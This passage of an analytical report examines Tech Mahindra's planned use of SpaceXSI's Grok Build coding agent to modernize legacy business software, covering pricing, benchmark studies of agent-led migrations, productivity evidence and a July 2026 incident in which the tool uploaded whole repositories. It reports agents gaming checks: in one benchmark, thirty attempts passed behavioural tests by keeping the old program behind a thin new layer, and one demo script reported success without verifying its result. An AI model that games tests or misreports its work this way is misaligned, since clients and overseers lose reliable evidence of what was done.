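Competitors have since moved ahead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 one day after Grok 4.7 and reported a score of 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and improved on most of Anthropic's tests. A day later Musk wrote that the upcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months. As of 6 December, Grok 4.8 had no official release date, price or benchmark results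 (Schock, *Grok 4.8*, 2026).

Using Grok Build does not tie Tech Mahindra to Grok models, because since 30 November the terminal agent has also offered models from Anthropic and Google and some open models. Access to OpenAI's models has been less stable. OpenAI had planned to cut Cursor off on 12 November but granted a temporary extension that day. On 2 December Grok Build's account on X announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 models would also become available, as ASCII.jp's *Cursorが「Grok Build」に統合 X特典からコーディングまでサブスク1つでお得に* (2026) reported. Engineers can use a competitor's model in Grok Build only as long as the competitor agrees to supply it.

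### Price and business plans

Grok Build is now far cheaper than at launch. On 12 October, SpaceXSI introduced a joint subscription for Grok, its coding tools and the social network X. Individual paid plans cost $8, $30, $100 and $200 a month. *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the two main kinds of team seat at $30 and $100 per person before tax. Large companies can negotiate their own terms, according to UA.News' *SpaceXSI announces unified subscription for Grok and Cursor*.

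At these prices, seats for a thousand Tech Mahindra engineers would cost between $30,000 and $100,000 a month, compared with $300,000 at the launch price. The total bill would depend more on use than on seat prices. A subscription includes a weekly allowance for SpaceXSI's own models, shared across Grok Build, the Grok apps and Grok Bot. Claude and Gemini cost extra from the first request, at the list prices outside developers pay.

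Teams and large companies also pay a surcharge of 25 cents per million tokens on many outside models. Cornelißen calculates that a team using 400 million tokens a month would pay $100 on top of the model's own price. That is a small sum, but agents reread the same files many times, and the tokens are counted each time. Customers who had a Cursor plan before October can keep it, with its monthly allowance for outside models, but cannot return to it after switching.

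### Large, old codebases

A large legacy system does not fit into a model's context. Grok 4.7 can take in 500,000 tokens at once, according to Tesla Mag's *Grok, l'IA d'Elon Musk*. At roughly ten tokens per line, Grok Build's own source code comes to more than eight million tokens, about 17 times that limit. Many banks have even larger systems. The agent therefore has to choose what to read, and it may miss a file it needs.

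The subagents that only read and search are probably Grok Build's most useful feature. Each can examine one part of the system without filling the main agent's context or damaging anything. Their weakness is that their summaries can omit important details. If a subagent reads a billing module and leaves out an odd rule about customers who joined before 1998, the main agent will plan its changes without that information.

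Plan mode also matters because it lets an engineer who knows the system spot such an omission before the agent edits anything. xAI gives the example of replacing a login system while the old one has to keep working. The agent identifies all the code that depends on the old logins and proposes a move in phases. An experienced engineer could check that list for missing programs in a few minutes, whereas finding the omission after the change might take days.

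The instruction file can hold rules that the code doesn't explain, such as the debt collector's need for exactly 12 columns. But someone has to know these rules to write them down, and old systems often outlast the people who knew them. Tests help only with the behaviour they cover. If the phone company had no test for the nightly file, the agent would have added the 13th column, passed every test and reported success.

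The engineer therefore still has to decide what the software should do. In the example, this includes choosing what to store for customers who never stated a language, and asking the debt collector whether its software can accept another column. The engineer also decides which actions the agent may take without asking, and how much evidence is enough before the change reaches real customers. Passing tests may be enough for a new menu on a form, but replacing a whole billing system requires much stronger evidence that the new program produces the same bills as the old one.

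## Modernizing old business software with a coding agent

Replacing a whole billing system is one of the hardest kinds of modernization, and many old programs never need replacing. An organization can sometimes modernize an old system without changing any code, for instance by moving it to a newer machine. A coding agent is most useful for rewriting code, so its value to a client depends partly on how much of the client's software needs rewriting.

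Tech Mahindra's guidance on this choice concerns mainframes, the large central computers that many banks and insurers use for high-volume work. Many mainframe programs are written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. *Choosing the Right Strategy and Approach for Your Mainframe Modernization*, by Bhasin, Demmita and Nag, sets out seven options and applies them to an invented company with 12 applications. The table below combines the two options for substantial rewriting. Its last column shows the company's processing load under each option, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

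| Option | What happens to the program | Time and risk | Load in the example (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire | The company switches it off and archives its data | Low | 300 |
| Keep | It stays on the mainframe | Low | 3,000 |
| Replace | A ready-made product takes over its job | Medium | 500 |
| Move unchanged | The same program runs on a different machine | Low to medium | 90 |
| Move with small changes | Engineers adjust it to suit a new platform | Medium | 0 |
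| Rewrite | Engineers restructure the code or design a new program around the old rules | Medium-high to high | 1,230 |

Only five of the 12 applications need rewriting, and they carry 24% of the load. Two mission-critical applications, which carry 43%, stay as they are because their owners will not accept any change. A third application also stays on the mainframe, where engineers update it with IBM's AI coding tool. Another is missing part of its source code, so the company may have to move it unchanged until someone can write a replacement. Real companies will have a different mix, but Tech Mahindra's specialists assumed that a client would leave its most important systems alone, so an agent would have no code to translate in those systems.

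In June 2026, four months before the SpaceXSI announcement, Tech Mahindra began selling this kind of work as "Agentic Development & Modernisation Services". *Tech Mahindra reveals agentic development & modernisation services* (Hill, 2026) lists four parts: converting old platforms into modular systems that AI tools can work with, using agents in software engineering, automating the monitoring and repair of running systems, and using AI for quality checks. The service relies on Tech Mahindra's own tools, Swifter.io and AppGinieZ, and Hill does not mention Grok Build. The October deal therefore probably adds another tool to the service, but Tech Mahindra has not explained how the tools will work together.

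### From inventory to switch-over

Suppose a bank is rewriting its COBOL savings program in Java, a newer language. The team first lists the programs, the data each one uses and the other systems that rely on them. An agent can trace many of these connections by reading the repository. Bhasin and colleagues cite a McKinsey case in which AI agents cut this kind of mapping from several weeks to hours. But an agent that sees only the repository will miss connections outside it, such as a spreadsheet that a branch office fills in from a nightly report.

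Next the team recovers the business rules, such as the minimum balance for a higher interest rate. An agent can read the code and describe each rule in plain language for an expert to check. Tech Mahindra already sells a similar framework called SAILONOMOUS. According to a Tech Mahindra brochure on the website of the software company Pega, it extracts rules from old code and turns them into a prototype. The client's staff can try the prototype before development begins, when a misunderstood rule is still easy to correct.

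The team then records what the old program does by running it on many inputs and saving the outputs, including the files and messages that other systems receive. An agent can write the scripts for this and invent inputs that reach rarely used parts of the code.

The recordings substitute for the complete specification that old systems often lack. The aim is behavioural equivalence, meaning that the new program gives the same output as the old one for every input. No team can test every input, so the recordings can support a claim of equivalence only for the cases they cover. They also preserve the old program's mistakes. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience at American Express to describe "broken-as-usual" behaviour, which departs from the original design but has become part of the product over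 time.

Translation is the stage most obviously suited to a coding agent. The agent writes the Java code, compiles it, runs the tests and fixes what fails. For the comparison, the old and new programs then process the same inputs, and a script lists every difference in their outputs. The agent can look for the cause of each difference, but someone who knows the business has to decide whether it is a fault or a welcome correction.

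Finally, the bank switches to the new system. Organizations often run both systems until they trust the new one with the real work, as Ferenczi and colleagues describe. An agent can watch for differences between the two during this period, though it may do little to shorten it. If the program does some calculations only at the end of the year, the bank may want to run both systems through a real year-end before turning the old one off.

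### A one-cent error in daily interest

A savings balance of 1,280.00 at 3.65% a year earns 1,280.00 × 0.0365 ÷ 365 = 0.128 in interest each day. The bank's old COBOL program stores money with two decimal places, so it must either cut off the third or round it. Fujitsu's *ROUNDED Phrase* and Micro Focus' *ROUNDED Option*, pages from two COBOL manuals, explain that COBOL normally cuts off the extra digits unless the programmer asks for rounding. This program doesn't ask for it, so it stores 0.12. An agent that translates the calculation into Java might round the result and store 0.13.

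One cent a day on a million such accounts comes to 10,000.00 a day, or 300,000.00 over 30 days if the bank adds the interest to the balance only at the end of the month. The bank would pay its customers that much more than before, and customers would be unlikely to complain.

Tests may not reveal the error either. If the agent writes them by reading the new code, it will calculate that 1,280.00 should earn 0.13 and use that as the expected answer. The new program will then pass, however many tests the agent writes this way, because the tests contain the same error as the code. Comparing the new program's output with the old program's recorded output reveals the error.

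| Balance | Exact interest | Old program | New program | Test written from the new code | Comparison with the recorded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280.00 | 0.128 | 0.12 | 0.13 | Expects 0.13 and passes | Expects 0.12 and fails |
| 1,240.00 | 0.124 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Expects 0.12 and passes | Expects 0.12 and passes |

The second row shows that the comparison also needs suitable inputs. Rounding and cutting off give the same result whenever the third decimal is below five, as it is for about half of all balances at this interest rate. A recording with a few thousand real accounts would almost certainly include some where the results differ, while one with only three round, invented balances, such as 1,000.00, 2,000.00 and 5,000.00, would show no difference.

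The comparison also cannot show which answer is right. If the bank's terms require rounded interest, the old program has been underpaying customers for years and the new one is correct. The bank would still want to learn this before the switch-over, so it can decide what to do about the past underpayments.

### Understanding old code

The argument that agents will speed up modernization depends on four premises: agents understand old code, they translate it correctly, teams can catch the remaining errors with little effort, and coding is the bottleneck. Of these, a recent industrial study most directly tested whether agents understand old code.

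In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code move 12 software features from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008, to the newer language C#. Shopping malls use the software to manage utilities and purchases. The agent received the old code, written instructions and a single request for each feature, and nobody corrected its work as it went. Alves, who maintains the old system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old code and checked how many the new code reproduced.

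The agent reproduced 70% of them: 92% in simple features, such as a list of brands, 81% in medium ones, and 47% in complex ones, such as a purchase request that needs several approvals. The 12 migrations together took 59 minutes and cost $50.29.

Of the 100 rules and operations that the agent failed to reproduce, it left out 94 and got six wrong. The largest group, 42, belonged to neighbouring functions such as data imports, reports and email notifications, although the agent had the code for them. For example, the old purchase-request feature emails the people who must approve a request and holds the request until they approve it. The new version saves the request but sends no emails, so a purchase can go ahead without approval.

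The agent did better where the original programmers had kept the rules in one place. It reproduced 92% of the rules in a medium feature built this way, but only 67% in a simple feature with half as many rules, where a check was in the code for a screen. Decades of quick fixes often scatter rules this way, so the systems that most need modernizing may also be the hardest for an agent to read.

Allowing only one request probably makes agents look worse than they would in a real project, where an engineer could send the agent back for the missing emails. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, is also now several versions old. The scoring seems sound because a second engineer checked the 160 business rules independently and agreed with Alves on 149 of them.

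In *COBOL-Coder*, a 2026 paper about a model trained for COBOL, specialists in the language compared such models to junior developers who produce first drafts. One participant thought the model shortened the path from an idea to a correct implementation. It is hard to test how well models read a real bank's code because, as *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) points out, COBOL that resembles production programs is rarely public. A good score on public programs is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on private ones.

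### Translating it correctly

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested translation more strictly by asking agents to move each of 20 open-source projects, including the widely used database SQLite, completely to a different language, framework, platform or build system. Eight AI models, four of them at several effort settings, made 520 attempts. The models had six to 30 hours per attempt, depending on the project, and no human help.

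An attempt had to pass three stages. First, an AI judge examined whether the old technology was really gone. The new version then had to match the original's recorded behaviour on all of the project's checks, which numbered 130,118 across the 20 projects. Finally, six other agents each had an hour to find a case where the old version worked and the new one failed.

Only 28 of the 520 attempts (5.4%) passed every check. The judge accepted 340 as genuine migrations, and 88 of those matched all the recorded behaviour. The six agents then found a fault in 60 of the 88. The hardest kind of task was moving to another language, which is the closest to converting COBOL to Java. It had four successes in 182 attempts.

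The check for old technology matters because an agent can pass every behavioural test by leaving the old program in place. Thirty attempts did this, sometimes behind a thin layer of new code. A client that relied only on passing tests could pay for a migration and still receive the old program.

These results understate what agents can contribute to a supervised project. Hong and colleagues gave no credit for near misses, and 58% of the genuine migrations passed at least 99% of the recorded checks. In one case, agents running four different models each failed a single check out of 21,769. The new website handled addresses differently, so old bookmarks and shared links would have stopped working. An engineer who knew about the problem could probably fix it quickly, but it is easy to miss because one failure in 21,769 checks looks negligible until customers report broken links.

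Hong and colleagues did not test a Grok model, but they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores about the same as Grok 4.7 on two of the three coding benchmarks in SpaceXSI's comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in four of 20 attempts at its highest effort setting. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in five of 20, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

COBOL adds its own difficulties. *SEDCoT* (2026) describes a COBOL program translated into C with two errors. COBOL counts the characters in a piece of text from one and C counts them from zero, so the translated program started reading one character too late. COBOL also checked a loop's stopping condition before the first round, so the loop should not have run at all, but the translation ran it once. Both errors produce code that compiles and looks reasonable.

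In *IRONPROOF*, Blain (2026) had a model translate 94 COBOL programs into Python in April and counted 54 as failures. That figure overstates the number of wrong translations because it includes programs that Blain's tool could not check. Blain also sells the tool, which translates COBOL by fixed rules, and so has an interest in showing that models alone are unreliable.

American Express also used a conventional program with fixed rules to translate the code. Ferenczi and colleagues used an AI agent to find gaps in the tests and to repair the translator when the old and new programs gave different results. Because the translator applies the same rules every time, if it rounds interest wrongly, it does so everywhere, and one repair corrects every case. An agent translating the code itself might handle two similar calculations differently. Tech Mahindra has not said whether Grok Build would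 translate code directly or help build tools like this one.

### Catching the errors

Teams can tolerate imperfect translation if they can find the errors with little effort. The best evidence that they can comes from the same benchmark that showed how often translation fails. When Hong and colleagues' checking agents found a fault, they typically needed about 17 minutes. The agents also had to prove each fault with a test that passed on the old version and failed on the new one, so nobody had to rely on an agent's claim alone. Agents can therefore usefully check migrations that they cannot yet complete alone.

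The checking agents needed a working copy of the old program, which a company may struggle to provide for a mainframe system. Ferenczi and colleagues handled this by running the COBOL code on ordinary computers, with simulated versions of the databases and other systems around it. Their method varies the inputs until it stops reaching new parts of the code. An agent then changes the old and new programs in matching ways so that the tests can reach the remaining parts. On an American Express program that resembled a production system, the tests reached 91.90% of the branches, the points where a program takes one path or another.

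The old and new programs agreed in every test that the method accepted, but the method discards changes that make them disagree. The coverage figure is more informative, and it shows that about one branch in 12 remained untested. The simulated databases also might not behave exactly like the real ones. The researchers tested only three programs, the largest with 4,114 lines, whereas a bank's full system can have millions.

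*Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026), which builds on this method, explains that ordinary testing is weaker because unit tests check small pieces separately and integration tests cover only a few paths through the whole system. Even thorough testing by users gives a limited guarantee when the documentation and test data are missing.

Asking another AI model to review a translation is cheap but less reliable. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes a translation that used the wrong type of exception, the signal a Java program sends when something goes wrong. The automatic checkers missed the mistake, and the AI judge still gave the translation five out of seven, a score that meant it was mostly accurate and needed only minor repairs.

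Mathematical proof is an alternative that can cover every input at once, but its results can disagree with the real COBOL system. Blain's tool turns both programs into formulas and searches for any input on which they differ. It found no difference in 606 of the 782 programs it could attempt. Blain reports that in an earlier test of a previous version, which involved running 49 proved programs written by other people, 24 of the proofs disagreed with the real system on at least one value. Blain also reports that the formulas don't cut off or round digits, so such a proof gives no assurance about the error in the interest example.

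Comparing the new program's behaviour with the old one's is therefore the best of these methods, and agents make it cheaper. It still requires a working old system, inputs that cover the unusual cases, and people to judge the differences. Those people's time may become the main constraint. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes checking as the biggest bottleneck in software development with AI agents.

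### Coding as the bottleneck

Faster coding shortens a project only in proportion to the share of its time spent on coding. Bhasin and colleagues write that testing often accounts for 40–50% of a modernization project. If an agent made all the other work instant and left testing unchanged, the project would still take 40–50% as long as before. If coding takes 30% of the time and an agent halves it, the whole project becomes 15% shorter, so a three-year project would finish about five months early.

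This makes one of Tech Mahindra's own claims look ambitious. According to the white paper, converting three million lines of code used to take more than 36 months and now takes less than 18 for a standard combination of technologies. If testing took 45% of the original 36 months, or about 16 months, a team that tested no faster would now have less than two months for everything else. The claim can be true only if AI has also greatly shortened testing, which Bhasin and colleagues say it can do. They don't name the projects behind the figures or explain how they measured them.

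*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out on Google's own code over 12 months. A language model generated 74.45% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. Halving the time would be very valuable to a client, but the saving is smaller than the share of code that the model generated, as one would expect if much of the time goes into other tasks.

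Another Google paper, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), makes the same point about several projects. Google counted a migration as a success if AI saved at least half of the total time. The saving on the code changes alone was higher in every case. Engineers still reviewed the AI's code as they would a colleague's, and added missing tests. Google calculated the time savings from records of past work or experts' estimates, so neither paper reports a controlled experiment.

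According to a customer story published by OpenAI, the work-management company Asana used AI agents to remove Enzyme, an old testing library, in two calendar weeks. Asana had expected the job to take at least five years and cost about $6 million. The models and computing cost about $12,000, and the work took a week and a half of engineering effort. An engineer checked in twice a day and reviewed every proposed change.

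OpenAI sells the agents and chose the story, and the saving is relative to a plan that Asana never carried out. Still, removing a library is a real modernization task, and the difference is too large for an inflated estimate to explain easily. The task was also unusually suitable for an agent because it involved replacing the same tool many times in tests, without changing what customers saw. Coding was probably the bottleneck in such work. A bank's savings program involves many more decisions about rules and requires a more careful switch-over.

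### Measured effects on developers' time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on developers more rigorously in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from projects they already knew, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed, though the data were compatible with an increase of 2% to 39%. The developers mainly used Cursor Pro, an early version of the editor that SpaceXSI now calls Grok Build. The product and its models have changed so much since then that the result is a poor guide to what Tech Mahindra would see today.

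METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, but METR thinks AI probably saved more time than these estimates suggest.

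Its main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

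*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save substantial time. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks matter, although it cannot show how much time AI would have saved on them.

Developers' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable, as METR found in its first trial, so Google's figure of half the time deserves some caution. An agent's effect on speed depends on the task and the person. METR's volunteers were improving projects they knew well. A Tech Mahindra engineer facing an unfamiliar billing system might gain more from an agent that can explain the code, or might be slower to notice what the agent has left out.

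OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more recent figures on how the company's own researchers use AI agents. By October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents.

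The success rate varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 43% success rate for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

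OpenAI measured its own agents, and the tasks were not modernization projects. Moving a bank's program is probably more like writing code for a working system than monitoring a training run, so the lower rates may be the better guide. An agent can still speed up a task it cannot finish alone. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. That is only a stated preference, but it suggests that unaided success rates leave out much of the benefit.

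### Results for Grok Build and Tech Mahindra

Neither SpaceXSI nor Tech Mahindra appears to have published measurements of how well Grok Build modernizes old software. SpaceXSI quotes the consultancy Bain & Company on a "step change in productivity and speed to market" on the page that introduced its partner network, but the quote includes no figure. SpaceXSI's benchmark scores measure other kinds of programming task and do not show whether an agent can preserve the behaviour of an old business system.

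Kilo, which makes a competing coding tool, tried the first Grok Build model on a small new program. The code followed the plan and passed its 14 tests, but one demonstration script reported success without properly checking the final result. The test was informal, and SpaceXSI has since replaced the model, but the script's flaw is a small instance of the problem in the interest example, where a passing check proved very little.

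Tech Mahindra has published figures for its other modernization work. In its brochure for Pega, the company claims a 15% improvement in productivity and a 20% improvement in quality, but does not explain what it measured or what it compared the results with. It also describes a project that moved more than 50,000 business rules from a mainframe application about 30 years old and saved the client $60 million a year. It does not state how many rules the project lost or changed, or how much of the saving came from AI. The project used Pega's software, so its results are not evidence about Grok Build.

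The mainframe white paper by Bhasin and colleagues relies on another company's result. In this McKinsey case, a bank expected to spend 700–800 hours on about 20,000 lines of code, and AI agents reduced the effort by nearly 40%, or roughly 300 hours. However, the saving is measured against an initial estimate, so it would be overstated if that estimate was too high.

Tech Mahindra could collect better evidence during its ordinary work by randomly assigning similar programs that a client wants to modernize to teams with and without Grok Build. It would then need to count all the hours worked until the client switches to the new version, including testing and review, and the faults the client finds in the following months.

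## What happens to client code sent to Grok Build

Before Tech Mahindra can modernize a client's software with Grok Build, the client has to let the agent read the code. Some of that code then normally goes to SpaceXSI's data centres, where the model runs. According to Rediff, Tech Mahindra promised that clients could adopt the service while meeting their governance, security and compliance requirements, but it did not explain how.

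The promise raises three separate questions: what code leaves the client's machines, what SpaceXSI stores, and whether SpaceXSI trains models on the code. For example, SpaceXSI could delete a file a second after receiving it, or keep it for a month without training on it. In July 2026 a researcher showed that Grok Build was sending whole repositories to SpaceXSI, and that the setting many users would have relied on to stop this only affected training.

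### Who controls the code

Suppose a bank hires Tech Mahindra to rewrite its savings program and gives an engineer access to the repository. The engineer runs Grok Build on a laptop. Whoever manages the laptop can limit which files Grok Build opens and where it connects. SpaceXSI controls what happens to the code after receiving it. It also has some control over what leaves the laptop, because it writes Grok Build and can change some of its settings remotely.

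The bank's rights and liabilities depend on who holds the SpaceXSI account. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, a customer may let contractors and consultants use its account on its behalf. If the bank holds the account, it chooses the storage settings and has its own contract with SpaceXSI, but it is liable for what Tech Mahindra's engineers do with the account.

If Tech Mahindra holds the account, its administrators choose the settings, and the company must guarantee to SpaceXSI that it has the right to submit the bank's code. The bank then depends mainly on its contract with Tech Mahindra. The partners have not said which arrangement they will use.

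If a Tech Mahindra engineer made a mistake, such as turning off a protective setting, the bank would probably have no claim against SpaceXSI and would have to seek compensation from Tech Mahindra. When a customer hires another company for engineering or integration work, SpaceXSI treats the work as a third-party service and accepts no liability for it, unless the order form says otherwise.

Old repositories sometimes contain personal data because programmers copied real customer records into test files. SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) requires an account holder that handles such data for another organization to guarantee that the organization has authorized SpaceXSI's involvement. Tech Mahindra would therefore need the bank's approval before an engineer opened those files with Grok Build.

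### The July 2026 uploads

The researcher who found the uploads, who publishes as cereblab, describes tests of Grok Build version 0.2.93 on ordinary consumer accounts in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026). cereblab put fake passwords and unique marker words in the test files and routed the program's traffic through a tool that could decrypt and record it. A marker in the recorded traffic would show which file had left the machine.

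In the clearest test, cereblab planted a marked file in a real software project and told the agent to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build still sent the entire repository to SpaceXSI, and the server accepted it. cereblab recovered the planted file word for word from the captured upload, along with the project's full change history. The test gave the same result on a second, unrelated project.

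In another test, cereblab used a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent never read. Grok Build had uploaded 5.10 GiB (about 5.5 GB) when cereblab stopped recording, and the upload was still running. Traffic to the model in the same session came to about 192 KB.

The service rejected four of the session's five requests to the model because the free allowance had run out, so the agent did very little work. The 192 KB therefore does not show how much data the coding task required, although Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes it that way. A smaller repository or a busier agent would have produced a much lower ratio. But the test does show that the upload did not depend on what the agent read, because it continued after the model had stopped answering.

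When cereblab let Grok Build open a file of fake passwords, the agent sent them to the model unmasked and also put them in an archive for storage. Sending the file to the model was normal, but the agent could have masked the passwords first.

Grok Build still uploaded the whole repository when users turned off the "Improve the model" setting, and SpaceXSI's server still reported that uploading was enabled. These users may have believed that their code stayed on their machines, when they had only opted out of training. TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* quotes an earlier marketing claim that "nothing from your codebase" reached the company's servers during a session. That could not have been true of the ordinary setup even without the uploads, because the model has to receive code to work on it.

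Other developers found signs of the same behaviour. One, wetlink, commented under cereblab's report that the program's log on another machine listed 339 queued uploads across four repositories. In one session, the program treated the user's entire home directory, which on most computers contains private documents, as the repository.

cereblab also compared Grok Build with rival tools. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not upload the repository. Google's Gemini tool did not do so while idle, but it reached its usage limit before cereblab could finish a realistic test. All these tools send the files they open, so a client that wants no code to leave its machines would have to reject them too.

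The captures show that Grok Build sent the repositories and SpaceXSI's servers accepted them, but not that SpaceXSI trained on the code or that its staff read it. cereblab did not test whether Grok Build also uploaded files that developers had set Git, the software that manages the repository, to ignore. Nor did it test business accounts with zero data retention, under which SpaceXSI does not store a customer's code or prompts after processing them. For Tech Mahindra's clients, this is the most important gap because they would probably use such accounts.

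### SpaceXSI's response

On 13 July, the day after cereblab's report came out, version 0.2.93 stopped uploading repositories. cereblab repeated the test six times and saw no uploads. The installed program had not changed, so SpaceXSI must have changed a setting on its servers. The Hacker News reported that a later version, 0.2.99, still contained the upload code, so SpaceXSI could have turned uploads back on without users installing anything.

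SpaceXSI said it had never kept code from customers with zero data retention. It told other users they could turn off storage with the /privacy command. cereblab tested the command and found it changed what SpaceXSI kept but did not block what the program sent. Musk promised that SpaceXSI would delete all user data uploaded up to that point.

In a later statement quoted in Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026), SpaceXSI acknowledged that it had stored data by default during the early beta, except for customers with zero data retention. It said it had ended this default for everyone on 12 July and was deleting the stored data. It also published Grok Build's source code, in which Willison found remnants of the upload code, apparently disabled.

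These steps quickly addressed the immediate problem, but SpaceXSI did not explain why it had collected whole repositories. Musk said keeping some data helps with debugging. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, objected that change histories and files containing passwords are useless for debugging.

Musk's explanation is plausible for the current files, since an engineer trying to reproduce an agent's mistake might need the same code. It is less clear why SpaceXSI needed years of history, though it used Git bundles, which are a convenient way to copy a project and normally include its history. Neither reason explains why users had to learn about the uploads from an outside researcher.

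Gergely argued that the incident was reason enough for a sensible company to ban Grok Build, and that rebuilding trust would probably take years. That seems too strict for a company that can run its own tests and restrict what the program sends. The argument is stronger for a company that would have to rely on SpaceXSI's assurances, because SpaceXSI's marketing had been wrong about this subject.

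### What outsiders can verify

Anyone with the right tools can record what a particular version of Grok Build sends from their machine. A security team can also check the code SpaceXSI published in July for anything that uploads files. Neither method shows what SpaceXSI does with client code after receiving it.

The promised deletion is therefore much harder to check. TNW reported that no independent audit had confirmed it, and none seems to have appeared since. Axios listed other unanswered questions, including how many users the uploads affected, how long SpaceXSI kept the data and whether anyone looked at it. An auditor with access to the storage systems and their logs might be able to answer some of them.

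The evidence on the client's side is also out of date, because cereblab's tests and the July source code predate the terminal agent's switch to Cursor's harness. Gergely describes Cursor's approach as more careful, saying that it indexes a project on the user's machine, sends numerical summaries of the code to its servers, and does not store the code there. That is encouraging, but the comparison that The Hacker News reported did not include Cursor.

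### Published Grok Build apps

Another security report in November concerned web apps that people had made and shared with a chat tool also called Grok Build. It did not involve repositories or the terminal agent. The security company Claroc found 35,578 apps that anyone could open without signing in, including 24 made by employees of SpaceXSI and X. These were 94.7% of the 37,571 apps that were still active, according to Cybernews' *Grok doxxes thousands of apps*. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount of confidential data* appears to apply that percentage to all 43,601 addresses that Claroc identified, but the correct figure for those is about 82%. Most of the apps were harmless, such as games and calculators, but about one in ten contained personal or internal business information. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy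 Contractor Data* reports that SpaceXSI said apps stay private until their creators share them, while Claroc found that the publishing screen preselected "Anyone with the link". Tech Mahindra's clients could face this risk if an engineer used the chat tool to build a prototype with their data.

### Zero data retention and the standard business terms

SpaceXSI normally stores business customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days to investigate misuse. According to its customer FAQ, *Security*, it does not train on them without explicit permission. The business terms also ban training, but "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". Grok Build shows users a screen asking for permission to keep data to improve the product and the model. A client should therefore find out who can change these settings or give that permission on its behalf.

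Zero data retention is much stricter. SpaceXSI promises to delete the code and the answer as soon as it delivers the answer, or within an hour of processing at the latest. It also promises to keep no logs or backups of them, even for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties and misuse, according to its *Zero data retention*, so SpaceXSI's written promise is stronger.

SpaceXSI advises most customers against turning on zero data retention, because it disables features that need stored data, such as discounted batch processing. But SpaceXSI's data processing addendum requires customers to use zero data retention for all personal data. Sending personal data without it is a material breach of the agreement, and SpaceXSI says it will not be responsible for the processing. A bank whose old test files contain customer records would therefore have to use zero data retention.

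Zero data retention applies to a whole team, and the team's administrator can usually turn it on or off. If Tech Mahindra held the account, its administrator could change the setting for every bank project run by that team. Each response from SpaceXSI's API shows whether the setting is on, so the bank could ask Tech Mahindra to record this and send an alert if it changes. The response cannot prove that SpaceXSI has deleted anything.

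SpaceXSI did not always document these rules clearly. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) shows that SpaceXSI added the sections on Grok Build to its security page on 28 July, more than two weeks after cereblab's report. A 16 June copy of SpaceXSI's guide for companies, *Enterprise Deployments*, lists six steps by which data moves through a session, and none of them is an upload of the repository.

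Engineers can also choose models from other companies in Grok Build, so another provider's rules may apply. Axios reported that Anthropic began keeping data from two new models for 30 days, although several business customers had zero-retention agreements. A client's contract with Tech Mahindra should therefore list the models that engineers may use and require approval for any change in how a provider stores the code.

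### A bank with passwords in its history

Under its business terms, SpaceXSI promises not to keep the bank's code or train on it if the bank uses a business account with zero data retention. But the terms only cover what SpaceXSI does with the code after receiving it, and an old repository can contain things that should never leave the bank.

Suppose a programmer at the bank saved the password for a customer database in a settings file in 2012. A colleague deleted it from the file a week later, but nobody changed the password. It no longer appears in the current files, but it is still in the repository's history and still works.

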